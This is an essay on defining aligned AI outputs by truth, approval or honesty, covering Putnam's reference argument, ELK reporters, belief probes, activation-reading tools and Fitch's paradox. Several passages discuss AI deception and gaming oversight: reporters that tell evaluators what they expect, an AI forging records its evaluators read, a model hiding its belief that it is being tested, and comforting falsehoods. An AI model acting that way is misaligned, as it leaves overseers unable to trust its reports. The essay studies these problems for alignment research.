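### What people mean by "true"

In *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues (2026) suggest that ordinary usage supports realism less clearly than realists often claim. Their review separates three judgements that people make about a statement: whether it could be true or false at all, whether it is true, and whether to assert it as true.

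The review takes three hypotheses from philosophy about how people judge whether a statement is true. People might compare the statement with the world, as a realist would expect, compare it with what they already believe, or check whether acting on it works. Oktar and colleagues do not conclude that any one of these describes everyone, and they point out that two people with the same evidence can disagree about what is true.

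Their discussion of which statements could be true is more awkward for the realist. If people expect a subject to be unknowable, as many do with questions about divinity, they may regard statements about it as poor candidates for truth. That is closer to Dummett's view. But the discussion concerns subjects that people think can't be investigated. Pain is an ordinary medical subject, and only the evidence about this patient is missing, so the discussion does not show how people would judge "She felt no pain".

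The review also describes experiments in which people knew exactly how accurate a statement was, yet judged it true or false depending on whether its source was trying to inform or deceive. An evaluator who does this might call an accurate reply untrue because the AI seemed untrustworthy. This is a reason not to let evaluators' use of the word "true" decide which outputs meet the standard. Nor can we learn whether the patient suffered from evidence about what people mean by the word.

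### What truth leaves out

The realist definition states only a necessary condition for alignment, because a true output can still be a bad one. For example, an AI tells the truth when it gives a poisoner the correct dose. An AI can also mislead without saying anything false. Nobody was with the patient, so "Nobody reported that she was in pain" is true, but her family would probably take it as good news.

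Evans and colleagues call a wider ideal "broad truthfulness". It rules out misleading people with true statements and requires a system to be open about the limits of its knowledge. They chose the narrower standard because it is easier to specify. They hoped users could make up much of the difference with follow-up questions, such as whether a day's independent research would change the user's mind. The family could ask whether anybody had been there to report pain, and a truthful AI that answered would have to say no.

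Many outputs, such as questions, requests, plans and poems, are neither true nor false. When an AI proposes a sequence of actions for the SmartVault, its forecast that the diamond will stay there is true or false, but the plan itself is good or bad. An approval definition covers plans and assertions in the same way, while a truth definition needs a supplement to cover plans. One could require that everything the AI claims about a plan be true, including its claims about the plan's downsides. Somebody would still have to decide whether the diamond was worth those downsides, and facts about what the plan would do cannot settle this unless there are also facts about value.

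### An evaluator who knows the facts

A mixed definition tries to combine the advantages of truth and approval by counting an output as aligned if and only if an evaluator who knew all the relevant facts would approve it. The evaluator still makes the judgement, written V(o, w) in the earlier notation, but it depends on the world and not just on the evidence. Google DeepMind's phrase "correctly endorsed" suggests something similar.

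This is still an approval definition for plans. Two evaluators who knew everything about the SmartVault might disagree about how much risk to the guards is acceptable, so it matters whose approval counts. But approval adds little to the definition for factual assertions. If the evaluator knows whether the patient was in pain and approves the reply because it is true, we could leave out the evaluator and get the same result.

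However, an informed evaluator might not approve all and only true assertions. A lenient one might still approve a comforting falsehood. To rule this out, one must either require truth separately or specify an evaluator who cares about truth above all.

Knowing more than the AI can also make an evaluator unfair. In Christiano's two-box example, an evaluator who knew where the diamond was might disapprove of the choice that the evidence favoured. Likewise, suppose an AI uses good statistics about similar patients to tell a family that a patient probably felt no pain, but she was one of the exceptions. A fully informed evaluator might reject this reasonable estimate. The mixed definition is therefore better for classifying the outcome than for deciding whether the AI was at fault. Evans and colleagues preserve this distinction by treating falsehood and negligence separately.

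The mixed definition has a further problem with facts that no possible evaluator could know. When we ask what an evaluator would approve of after learning such a fact, we are asking about an impossible situation. On a standard account of counterfactuals, any conditional that starts from an impossibility is trivially true. It would then be true both that the evaluator would approve of the reply and that the evaluator would disapprove of it.

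We could avoid this by dropping the evaluator's knowledge and applying V directly to a complete description of the world, but only if that description includes whether the patient was in pain. An anti-realist will not assume that it does, so the mixed definition cannot classify the patient's case without the realist's conception of truth.

### Putnam's argument about reference

Truth conditions depend on reference. "She felt no pain" is about the patient only if "she" refers to her, and about pain only if "pain" refers to pain. In the 1970s and 1980s, Putnam used his model-theoretic argument against realism, claiming that nothing a realist can appeal to makes words refer to one set of things rather than another.

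Part of the argument is simple mathematics. Let an interpretation I assign an object I(a) to each name a, and a set of objects I(F) to each predicate F. "a is F" is true if I(a) belongs to I(F). Now choose any rearrangement π of the objects and apply it to everything:

I*(a) = π(I(a)) and I*(F) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(F)}

Then I*(a) belongs to I*(F) exactly when I(a) belongs to I(F). Every sentence keeps its truth value even though its words now refer to different things, so truth values alone cannot determine what words refer to.

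Putnam went further, using theorems from logic. Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems) implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences has a model, an interpretation in some collection of objects that makes them all true. If the world contains enough things, we can match them with the objects in a suitable model and interpret the sentences as being about those things. So any consistent theory, even a mistaken one, is true under some interpretation. Realists hold that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. Putnam asked what could make it false if every interpretation that fits our theory and our observations is equally good.

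Two objects are enough to show the effect. Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond in the SmartVault with a glass copy. Object 1 is the diamond, now in the thief's bag, and object 2 is the copy, now in the vault. A teacher who trusts the camera says, "The diamond is in the vault, and the copy is not."

| Interpretation | "the diamond" | "the copy" | "in the vault" | The teacher's two claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
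| Intended | 1 | 2 | {2} | both false |
| Names and predicate swapped | 2 | 1 | {1} | both false |
| Only the names swapped | 2 | 1 | {2} | both true |
| Only the predicate swapped | 1 | 2 | {1} | both true |

Swapping everything changes nothing, as the formula predicts, but swapping only the names makes both of the teacher's mistakes true. Each name can refer to either object and the predicate can stand for any of four sets, so there are 16 possible interpretations. Two of them make the teacher right.

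More claims do not necessarily help. If the teacher adds that the diamond scratches glass, we can let "scratches glass" stand for the set containing only object 2. As long as every word is open to reinterpretation, we can make all the teacher's claims true unless they contain a contradiction or require more than two objects.

### Cheap truth inside a network

C. Trout applied this idea to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Here the objects are parts of a predictor's neural network, and a reporter translates between them and English. Trout pointed out that it would not be enough for developers to guarantee that whatever the reporter says is true of the network under the interpretation it uses. Training rewards the reporter for agreeing with the teacher, and in a large network some interpretation will probably make the teacher's answers true. Trout called this kind of truth "cheap".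 The interpretation might, for example, connect the word "diamond" with the network's representation of eggs.

A scrambled interpretation has an advantage over the intended one wherever the teacher is wrong, as in the vault. Adding more answers and penalising complicated reporters should remove some scrambled interpretations, because different parts of a network rarely have exactly the same structure. But a reporter might also learn a general method for constructing an interpretation that fits whatever the teacher would say. Trout called such a reporter a "Gödelizer", after Gödel's completeness theorem.

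This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what a network represents, but a less serious one for a definition that applies to outputs. The user reads an English sentence, "The diamond is in the vault", which means what English speakers mean by it, however the reporter arrived at it. With that meaning, it is false. Showing that the output has no definite truth condition would require Putnam's general argument, which applies to English as well.

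### Causal history and intended interpretation

In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) accepted the mathematics of Putnam's argument but took it to refute only global descriptivism, the view that all our words get their reference together, from whatever makes our theory true. We can introduce a few new words with the help of old ones. For example, astronomers who already understood "planet" and "Uranus" could use "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. But if all our words were introduced at once, there would be no old words to fix what the new ones refer to, and almost any interpretation would do. On this reading, realists are still free to look for a constraint on reference that comes from outside the theory.

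Causal history is one candidate. Speakers learn "diamond" from other speakers, in a chain that leads back to stones that people dug up and cut. The owner's phrase "the diamond" goes back to the stone the owner bought, which is now in the thief's bag. Nobody used the phrase for the glass copy. This history excludes the interpretations that swap the names, and the history of "in the vault" excludes the one that swaps only the predicate.

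Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. We can reinterpret its words too, including "cause", so that it comes out true along with the rest of what we believe. Lewis answered that the constraint on reference is the causal connection itself, not our acceptance of sentences about it. This seems right, because a causal connection, like a rope holding a boat to a quay, does not depend on how we interpret the word for it.

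Lewis favoured a constraint based on the idea that some classes of things are more natural than others. On this view, "cat" refers to cats and not to an arbitrary collection of cats, shoes and planets, partly because cats form a more natural class. Van Fraassen (1997), in an article also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, considered this a substantial commitment, since it requires that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary. He thought we could avoid the paradox without it. English speakers cannot seriously wonder whether "cat" refers to cats, because they would have to use "cat" in its ordinary sense to ask.

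Van Fraassen's answer suits the AI's reply to the family, which is in a language they speak, but it doesn't help with the inside of a neural network, because nobody speaks that language. The network's structure alone may not be enough to tell what it represents, since an unlabelled model of the solar system could pass for a model of an atom. Its training history may be more useful. Trout suggested following a network throughout its training, so that researchers could see when a feature first appeared and what data the network was learning from at the time.

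Evans and colleagues offer a practical way to identify the intended interpretation of an output. If a statement is ambiguous, evaluators weight each reading by how likely listeners are to understand it that way, judge the accuracy of each reading, and add up the weighted scores. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is accurate if "biggest" means tallest and inaccurate if it means largest in volume. If nine listeners in ten would take it to mean tallest, the statement scores about 0.9. Scrambled readings get no weight, because no listener would take "the diamond" to mean the copy. Listeners' understanding therefore helps determine what a statement means, but not whether it is true given that meaning.

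Putnam's argument gives approval no advantage over truth, because "The evaluator would approve this output" is also made of words, and someone free to reinterpret "approve" could make the sentence true of any output.

### When the concept is at fault

Some claims are hard to judge true or false even when no evidence is missing. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the claim that miasma was present at a party seems true if "miasma" means whatever really causes the outbreaks people attribute to it, but false if it means bad air that causes disease by itself. The word's causal history favours the first reading but does not make it precise. People once blamed miasma for cholera and malaria too, so that history leads to bacteria in water and parasites in mosquitoes as well as to viruses. Someone who had watched every virus pass from guest to guest would still not know whether to call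 the claim true. Christiano and colleagues consider what the AI should say to be a question for philosophy, not machine learning.

They also imagine asking an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. People have used the word "strawberry" for fruit that grew on plants, and their past use may not settle whether it covers an object that an AI assembled from atoms. A complete list of the atoms would not settle it either.

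Christiano and colleagues recommend asking for the object's history instead. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. An assembled strawberry has no such history, and the AI can report this whether or not the object counts as a strawberry. Likewise, if a thief has replaced half of a diamond's atoms, it is clearly false that nothing has happened to the diamond, whether or not it is still the original.

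The realist definition can handle such cases by requiring an assertion to be true on every reading that past use allows. Neither "This is a strawberry" nor "This is not a strawberry" then meets the standard, but "I assembled this from atoms" does. The rule works only if Putnam's scrambled interpretations have already been excluded, because if they counted as allowed readings, almost nothing except logical truths would pass.

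An answer can be true on every allowed reading and still omit something important to the person asking. Trout gives the example of someone who keeps a lump of jade in a vault in 1763, a century before people discovered that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. An AI predicts that a chemical process will turn the owner's jadeite into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade will still be in the vault, "yes" is true but leaves out a change the owner might care about a great deal. Trout would have the AI add that its answer omits details beyond the owner's understanding.

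A better concept of disease would have helped the people who believed in miasma, but even with a better concept of pain, the patient's family would not know whether she felt any.

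## Putting honesty in place of truth

An AI cannot find out whether the patient felt any pain, but it can tell her family what it believes. On the honesty view, an assertion meets the standard for alignment only if it reports the AI's own belief, whether or not that belief is true. The view is neutral on whether there is a fact about her pain that nobody could establish, because its standard depends on what the AI believes when it answers.

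### Honest mistakes

Friedl and colleagues give exact definitions of both ideas. Let Y be whatever the question is about, such as whether the patient was in pain, and let y be the value that the AI gives as its answer. The answer is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

Pr_A is the probability according to the AI's model of the world, which may be wrong, so an honest answer is the AI's best guess.

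In their example, a football referee has to decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen are wrong and he repeats their mistake, his call is honest but untrue, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he mistakenly believes they took bribes and overrules a correct call. He is honest too, although he had all the information he needed and misjudged it.

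### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 in the same paper gives conditions under which honest answers are always true. It applies to an agent that is "in a position to correctly guess" Y, meaning that whatever the agent observes, one value of Y is the most likely given those observations and is the true value with probability 1. The theorem states that such an agent's best guesses are always correct once it is capable enough, which makes its honest policies exactly its truthful ones.

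The proof builds on a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that an agent that performs almost optimally under every change to its environment must have learnt an almost correct causal model of that environment. Let δ be the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy.

1. For small δ, the agent's probabilities differ from the objective ones by at most Cδ, where C is a constant.
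2. If the agent is in a position to guess Y, its observations give the true value an objective probability of 1. The agent's own probability for that value is therefore at least 1 − Cδ.
3. Once Cδ is less than one half, the agent considers the true value more likely than any other, so its best guess is true.

The patient's case does not meet the condition, because no observation gives either possibility a probability of 1, even for a more capable AI. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change anything else that its reward depends on, so it does not cover an AI that can forge the chart its evaluators will read.

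### An even probability

Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot know the truth can always be honest by giving its best guess. But their definition has an odd result in the patient's case. Suppose the AI knows only that about half of comparable patients are in pain. It then considers "She felt no pain" and "She was in pain" equally probable, so both count as honest. If it put the chance that she felt no pain at 51%, an unqualified "She felt no pain" would be the only honest answer. Evans and colleagues would call that answer negligent.

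The result depends on how one understands the question. Friedl and colleagues treat it as a request for a best guess, but they mention other readings, including a request for the AI's credence, or degree of belief. They accept that the definition of honesty would have to change with the reading. The credence reading would serve the family better. The honest answer is then something like "From what I know of other patients, it is as likely as not that she was in pain." The AI can give this answer even though nobody could ever verify whether she was in pain.

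An anti-realist might still hesitate to give each possibility a probability of one half, because the two add up to 1, which means the AI is certain that she either was or was not in pain. Someone who declines to assert excluded middle in her case might prefer an AI that reports little support for either claim.

An honest AI can also hold convenient beliefs. Suppose a hospital trains an AI on records that staff have edited so that every death looks peaceful. The AI would be honest when it said that a patient felt no pain, because it would believe it. Testing the AI on monitored patients would show that it is wrong about how often patients die in pain. But if patients who die unobserved suffer more often, perhaps because nurses sit with those who complain, no test would reveal its error about them. A developer who wants more than sincerity has to require that the AI's beliefs fit the evidence,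 which brings back the norm of warranted assertion.

### Why ask for beliefs when truth is available?

Trout argued for reporting an AI's beliefs even about things people could find out. One reason was that nobody has defined truth, in the sense of agreement with reality, precisely enough for developers to train on it. Another was that a reporter that states what is really in the SmartVault has to do a great deal of science, whereas a translator only has to put the predictor's conclusions into English.

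Trout gave most weight to a different point, that a reporter which corrects the predictor's mistakes also hides them. Suppose the predictor wrongly believes that the diamond is safe, and the reporter says that it is gone. People then learn that the diamond is gone, but not that the system running the vault is mistaken. Trout thought that knowing an AI's beliefs was necessary, and possibly sufficient, for getting it to do what people intend.

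This is a good argument for anyone who has to oversee an AI. It is weaker for the patient's family, who asked about her, not the AI. But in her case the two aims do not conflict, because no reporter could offer anything better than a well-founded belief.

### Is belief a hidden fact too?

The honesty view has little advantage if an AI's beliefs are as hard to establish as the patient's pain. But while the traces of her last minutes are gone, a language model's internal numbers are stored on a computer. Researchers can run the model again from the same starting point, change any number and see how the output changes. So as long as somebody keeps the model and its inputs, any belief the model may have is hidden from evaluators only because they do not know how to read it.

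It is harder to say whether a model has beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a quick argument that it does. Many models can correctly name the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know it. Knowledge is a kind of belief, so they have beliefs. This argument depends on taking the word "know" literally, and people also say that a thermostat "knows" the temperature. The paper therefore examines whether a model's internal states are beliefs or some other kind of representation. On its account, a belief differs from other representations in being defective if it is not true.

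Sceptics reply that a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text.

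Researchers often measure people's beliefs by offering them bets or paying them more for more accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this would work with language models, which cannot receive money and may not care about it. (A bet on the patient's pain would not work with people either, because nobody could settle it.) They propose looking inside the model for a representation that plays the role of belief, and give four conditions for recognising one.

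- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent with one another, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning does not change the result.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

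A representation can meet each condition to different degrees, and no single condition is enough. For example, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small separate models, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activity. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

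To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse in the expected way. Suppose they push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then advises someone to take a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably relying on that representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims that a model could not reasonably have a firm opinion about, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". If a probe finds a confident belief about such a claim, either the model is overconfident or the probe is measuring something else. The claim "She felt no pain" would serve the same purpose.

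They allow that language models may have no representation that meets the conditions, in which case speaking of the models' beliefs would not be very useful. A model might also meet the conditions only in part. There may then be no definite answer to whether it believes a given claim, just as there may be none to whether a half-replaced diamond is the original. An honesty standard would therefore have borderline cases too, but they would come from the vagueness of "belief" and not from lost evidence.

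### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's beliefs without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, x⁺, which answers "yes", and x⁻, which answers "no". A probe converts the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes each statement, into probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻). Burns and colleagues first subtract the average activations for all "yes" statements from those for each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no", so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the word.

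Training then adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, a probe could get a perfect score by outputting one half every time. The second term prevents this, because it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

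| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

An even probability therefore has 25 times the loss of a confident verdict. The loss is the same for (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), so the method only sorts statements into two groups, and researchers still have to work out which group is true. A finished probe can output 0.5 for a particular claim, but training favours probes that seldom do.

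This assumes more than bivalence, which implies that "she felt no pain" is either true or false, but not that the AI has made up its mind about it. The first term separately assumes it is certain that either a claim or its negation holds, since only then do their probabilities add up to 1. A probe that finds little support for either, as in the last row, therefore has the highest loss in the table. Either of the two lower rows could describe an honest AI's view of the patient, but the training pushes the probe away from both.

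Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. On average it was about 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. But the questions had known answers, so the tests could not show how the method treats a claim that nobody can settle.

Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and others, who later worked on MONA, criticised the method in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question mentions a nurse and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score without learning anything about truth.

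A real probe can use only features it can read from the model's activations, so the proof does not show that the method must fail in practice. The experiments are stronger evidence against the method. When the researchers added one of two random words to the end of film reviews, many probes learnt to detect the word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, probes tended to predict that opinion. This is a problem for anyone who wants to find an AI's own beliefs, because a model that reads a text also has to represent what other people believe.

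### Probes with a third answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that classifies claims as true, false or neither. They count a claim φ as true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a chosen threshold, where K is what the model has learnt in training. They count it as false if P(not-φ | K) reaches a threshold, and as neither if both probabilities fall short. They do not assume that the two probabilities add up to 1, so a model can lack support for both a claim and its negation.

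They tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on roughly 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. About 6,300 of these were "neither" statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The probe combines three detectors, for true, false and neither, and uses every word of a statement, while many earlier probes used only the end.

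Probes with only two answers often confidently classed the invented statements as true or false. Asking the models directly did not solve the problem, because they tended to overuse one answer. The new probe did better, including on subjects it had not trained on. Its results also showed that truth and falsehood lie along two nearly independent directions inside the models, rather than at opposite ends of a single line. A measure of how many independent directions the two signals occupy was 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas a single line would have given a value close to 1.

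Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested something like Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. They pushed the models' activations along the direction for "true" and compared the effects on the correct word and a random one. The effects differed by 0.439 standard deviations for their probe and 0.155 for a simple probe with two answers. But another older probe reached 0.411, so a direction can influence a model's output without being a reliable guide to truth on new subjects.

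"Neither" here describes what the model has learnt, and does not imply that the statement itself is neither true nor false. The invented names also limit what the experiment shows about the patient. A probe might learn to recognise unfamiliar names, but "She felt no pain" is made of ordinary words and lacks only evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad recommend further tests with more natural examples.

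Follow-up work suggests that the difference matters. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that relabels some "neither" statements as true and records which of the model's other judgements change, including true statements it no longer treats as true. The test uses invented and fictional statements and compares the models' internal representations with their answers. As the title indicates, beliefs are more stable where the subject is familiar. How a model handles an unsupported claim may therefore depend on whether the subject appeared in its training data, as hospital patients often do.

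### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what its designers chose to look for. Some newer tools instead describe what a model is representing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such tool, built from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction.

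Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed that someone was testing it but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. An honesty standard needs this kind of evidence, which can show a difference between what a model believes and what it tells people.

However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description could help the second copy reconstruct the activation and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, but they can still contain errors.

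A more recent method produces output that people can check. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction in another model. Anyone can run the other model on an example and measure the activation. One version found such texts for 89% of a set of features not seen in training, and it reproduced new activations better than a natural language autoencoder did. The check shows whether a text activates the direction, but not what the direction means. If the examples were all about peaceful deaths, someone would still have to decide whether the model believed that this patient had died peacefully or was only thinking about peaceful deaths.

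Other tools read out single concepts. One of them, the Jacobian lens, picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens so that it more reliably finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

The need for such tools is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

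Suppose an AI tells the patient's family "She felt no pain" while a tool translates its activations as "no information about this patient, the family wants comfort". An evaluator would have evidence that the reply was dishonest, even though nobody could establish whether it was false. The strength of that evidence would depend on the tool. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve and evaluate monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly.

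## Whether some truths could never be approved

The patient's case cannot show that some truths go unapproved, because an anti-realist need not accept that there is any truth about her last minutes. A more ordinary example is harder to dismiss. Suppose a hospital logs the drugs its staff hand out. The log has thousands of entries, and reviewers read only a small sample before the hospital deletes the log at the end of the year. An AI that also checks the log writes in a file, "Entry 4,812 is wrong, and no reviewer will ever judge it wrong."

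People can check each half of this sentence. A reviewer could compare entry 4,812 with the pharmacy's stock, and after the year ends, someone could check whether any reviewer had judged that entry wrong. Since the reviewers skip most of the log, some sentences like this one are bound to be true. Yet no reviewer could correctly approve one, because she would have to judge the entry wrong, and that would make the sentence false.

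### The Church-Fitch proof

The log sentence has the same form as the sentence used in Fitch's 1963 proof, which philosophers call the knowability paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fitch learnt of the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church.

Fitch proposed, roughly, that something is valuable to a person if there is some truth such that she would desire the thing if she knew that truth. If there are truths she could not possibly know, this proposal counts everything as valuable to her, because it is trivially true that she would desire anything if she knew one of them. Fitch therefore limited his proposal to truths that a person could know. The same problem arises for approval by a fully informed evaluator.

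As before, Kp means that someone, at some time, knows that p, and ◇ means "it is possible that". The proof follows.

1. Suppose that every truth is knowable: for every p, p → ◇Kp.
2. Suppose also that q is true and no one ever knows it: q ∧ ¬Kq.
3. Line 2 states a truth, so by line 1 someone could know it: ◇K(q ∧ ¬Kq).
4. Imagine that someone does know it: K(q ∧ ¬Kq).
5. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them: Kq ∧ K¬Kq.
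6. People can know only what is true, so K¬Kq implies ¬Kq. But line 5 also includes Kq, which is a contradiction.
7. Line 4 is therefore false. Since pure logic was enough to refute it, it could not have been true: ¬◇K(q ∧ ¬Kq).
8. This contradicts line 3. Anyone who keeps line 1 must give up line 2, whatever q is: ¬(q ∧ ¬Kq).
9. In classical logic, it follows that q → Kq. For every truth, there is someone who knows it at some time.

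Line 9 is absurd. W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn, who drew attention to the proof again in 1976, thought it refuted the view that every truth is verifiable. Williamson likewise sees it as an embarrassment to philosophers who had overlooked a simple counterexample, not as a paradox. Others find it strange that a modest claim about what people could know implies an absurd one about what they do know.

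The patient's case left open whether there are facts that no one could know. For anyone who accepts classical logic, the proof settles the question. If q is a truth that no one ever knows, then "q, and no one ever knows q" states a fact that no one could know, though q itself may be easy to check.

### From knowledge to approval

Line 6 uses the fact that people can know only what is true. Reviewers, however, can mistakenly approve false claims. To prove the same result for approval, we instead assume that a coherent reviewer never approves both q and "no one ever approves q" at the same time. Let Aq mean that some reviewer approves q at some time.

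- Suppose a reviewer approves "q, and no one ever approves q".
- A reviewer who approves two claims together approves each of them. So she approves q, and she also approves "no one ever approves q".
- A coherent reviewer does not do this, so no coherent reviewer could approve the whole sentence.
- If every truth could win a coherent reviewer's approval, the sentence would therefore never be true. In classical logic, it follows that q → Aq, so some reviewer at some time approves every truth.

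This adapts published arguments about rational belief, which does not guarantee truth either. The encyclopedia lists versions by J. L. Mackie (1980), Dorothy Edgington (1985), Neil Tennant (1997) and Crispin Wright (2000). In *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, Wright considered sentences of the form "Q and no thinker will ever rationally believe that Q". A clear-headed thinker who investigates such a sentence either finds that Q is false or comes to believe Q. If she comes to believe Q, she notices that she does and rejects the claim that no thinker will ever rationally believe it.

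People do not always know what they believe. In *Fitch's Paradox and Level-Bridging Principles*, San borrows the example of John, who sincerely defends the equality of the sexes but regularly treats women as less intelligent than men. He seems to believe that women are inferior while believing that he doesn't believe it. A formal verdict is harder to overlook than a prejudice, and a reviewer who has just marked an entry as wrong normally knows that she has. But an automated evaluator made of several programs might approve a long report without detecting that one sentence in it was about the evaluator's own verdicts.

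That would not help anyone who wants approval to match truth. A reviewer who approved the log sentence would have judged the entry to be wrong, which would make the sentence false. The sentence can therefore be true only if no reviewer approves it.

### An evaluator's own mistakes

San proved that "every truth could be believed" implies "every truth is believed" under much weaker assumptions than Mackie had made. To apply the result to approval, suppose a single evaluator gives each claim one final verdict. Besides some routine logic, two assumptions about her are enough. She never approves both a claim and its denial, and if she approves "I approve p", then she approves p.

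The reviewer cannot approve the sentence "Entry 4,812 is wrong, and the reviewer's final verdict is that it is right." If she did, she would approve the claim that the entry is wrong. She would also approve the claim that her verdict is "right", so by the second assumption her verdict really would be "right". She would then have approved a claim and its denial, which the first assumption rules out.

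Now suppose that an evaluator who meets San's assumptions could approve every truth. No sentence of this form could then be true, so she could never approve anything false. Her approval would guarantee truth, as knowledge does, so Fitch's original proof would show that she already approves every truth.

This version matters more for AI oversight than the log sentence. An evaluator can admit that she was wrong last week, but she cannot approve a true report that her final verdict on a particular entry is mistaken, even though she would presumably want an AI to tell her. A second evaluator could approve that report, but could not approve a similar one about his own final verdicts.

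### When looking changes the answer

Someone might define alignment by what an evaluator would say if she examined an output, even if nobody ever does. Suppose an AI writes "No one will ever examine this output" in a file that nobody ever opens. The statement is true, but it would be false if an evaluator examined it, and a careful evaluator would notice this and reject it. The definition therefore counts a true statement as not aligned.

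The definition can also count a false statement as aligned. The sentence "A qualified reviewer is reading this sentence" is false while it is in the same unopened file, but a qualified reviewer who examined it would find it true and approve it.

Both results are examples of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978. It occurs when we define a property by the outcome of a test that can change whether the thing has the property. Knowles (2024), in *Knowability paradox, decidability solution?*, mentions the physical example of a thermometer that slightly alters the temperature of the water it measures. Measuring the Moon does not change its size. Similarly, checking most claims an AI makes, including the plain claim that entry 4,812 is wrong, does not change whether they are true.

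In 1982 the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga raised a similar objection to the view that truth is what people would believe in ideal conditions. *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* (Brogaard and Salerno, 2005) sets out his argument line by line. In a simplified version, let I be the claim that conditions are ideal for judging anything.

1. According to the view, I is true if and only if people would believe I if ideal conditions obtained.
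2. Suppose ideal conditions did obtain. Then I would be true, so by the view itself people would believe I.
3. So people would believe I if ideal conditions obtained, whether or not these conditions do obtain.
4. By line 1, I is true.

An anti-realist theory of truth seems to imply that someone is already in a perfect position to judge everything. Plantinga concluded from this that the only sensible anti-realists are those who believe in God.

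Brogaard and Salerno reply that an anti-realist can follow Putnam and give each claim its own good conditions, so the conditions for judging I can differ from the ones that I describes. But they found that the same problem arises for another claim, "conditions are good for judging some claim or other". Conditions that are good for judging this claim are, trivially, good for judging some claim. The same reasoning then shows that the claim is necessarily true, so there could not have been a world without anyone to judge. Intuitionistic logic does not avoid this conclusion, because the argument uses no step that intuitionists reject.

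Wright suggested a repair that puts the examination condition first: if someone examined a claim in good enough circumstances, then the claim would be true if and only if she believed it. "No one will ever examine this output" is no longer a counterexample, because if someone examined the output, the claim would be false and she would not believe it. Sentences of Fitch's kind are no longer counterexamples for the same reason.

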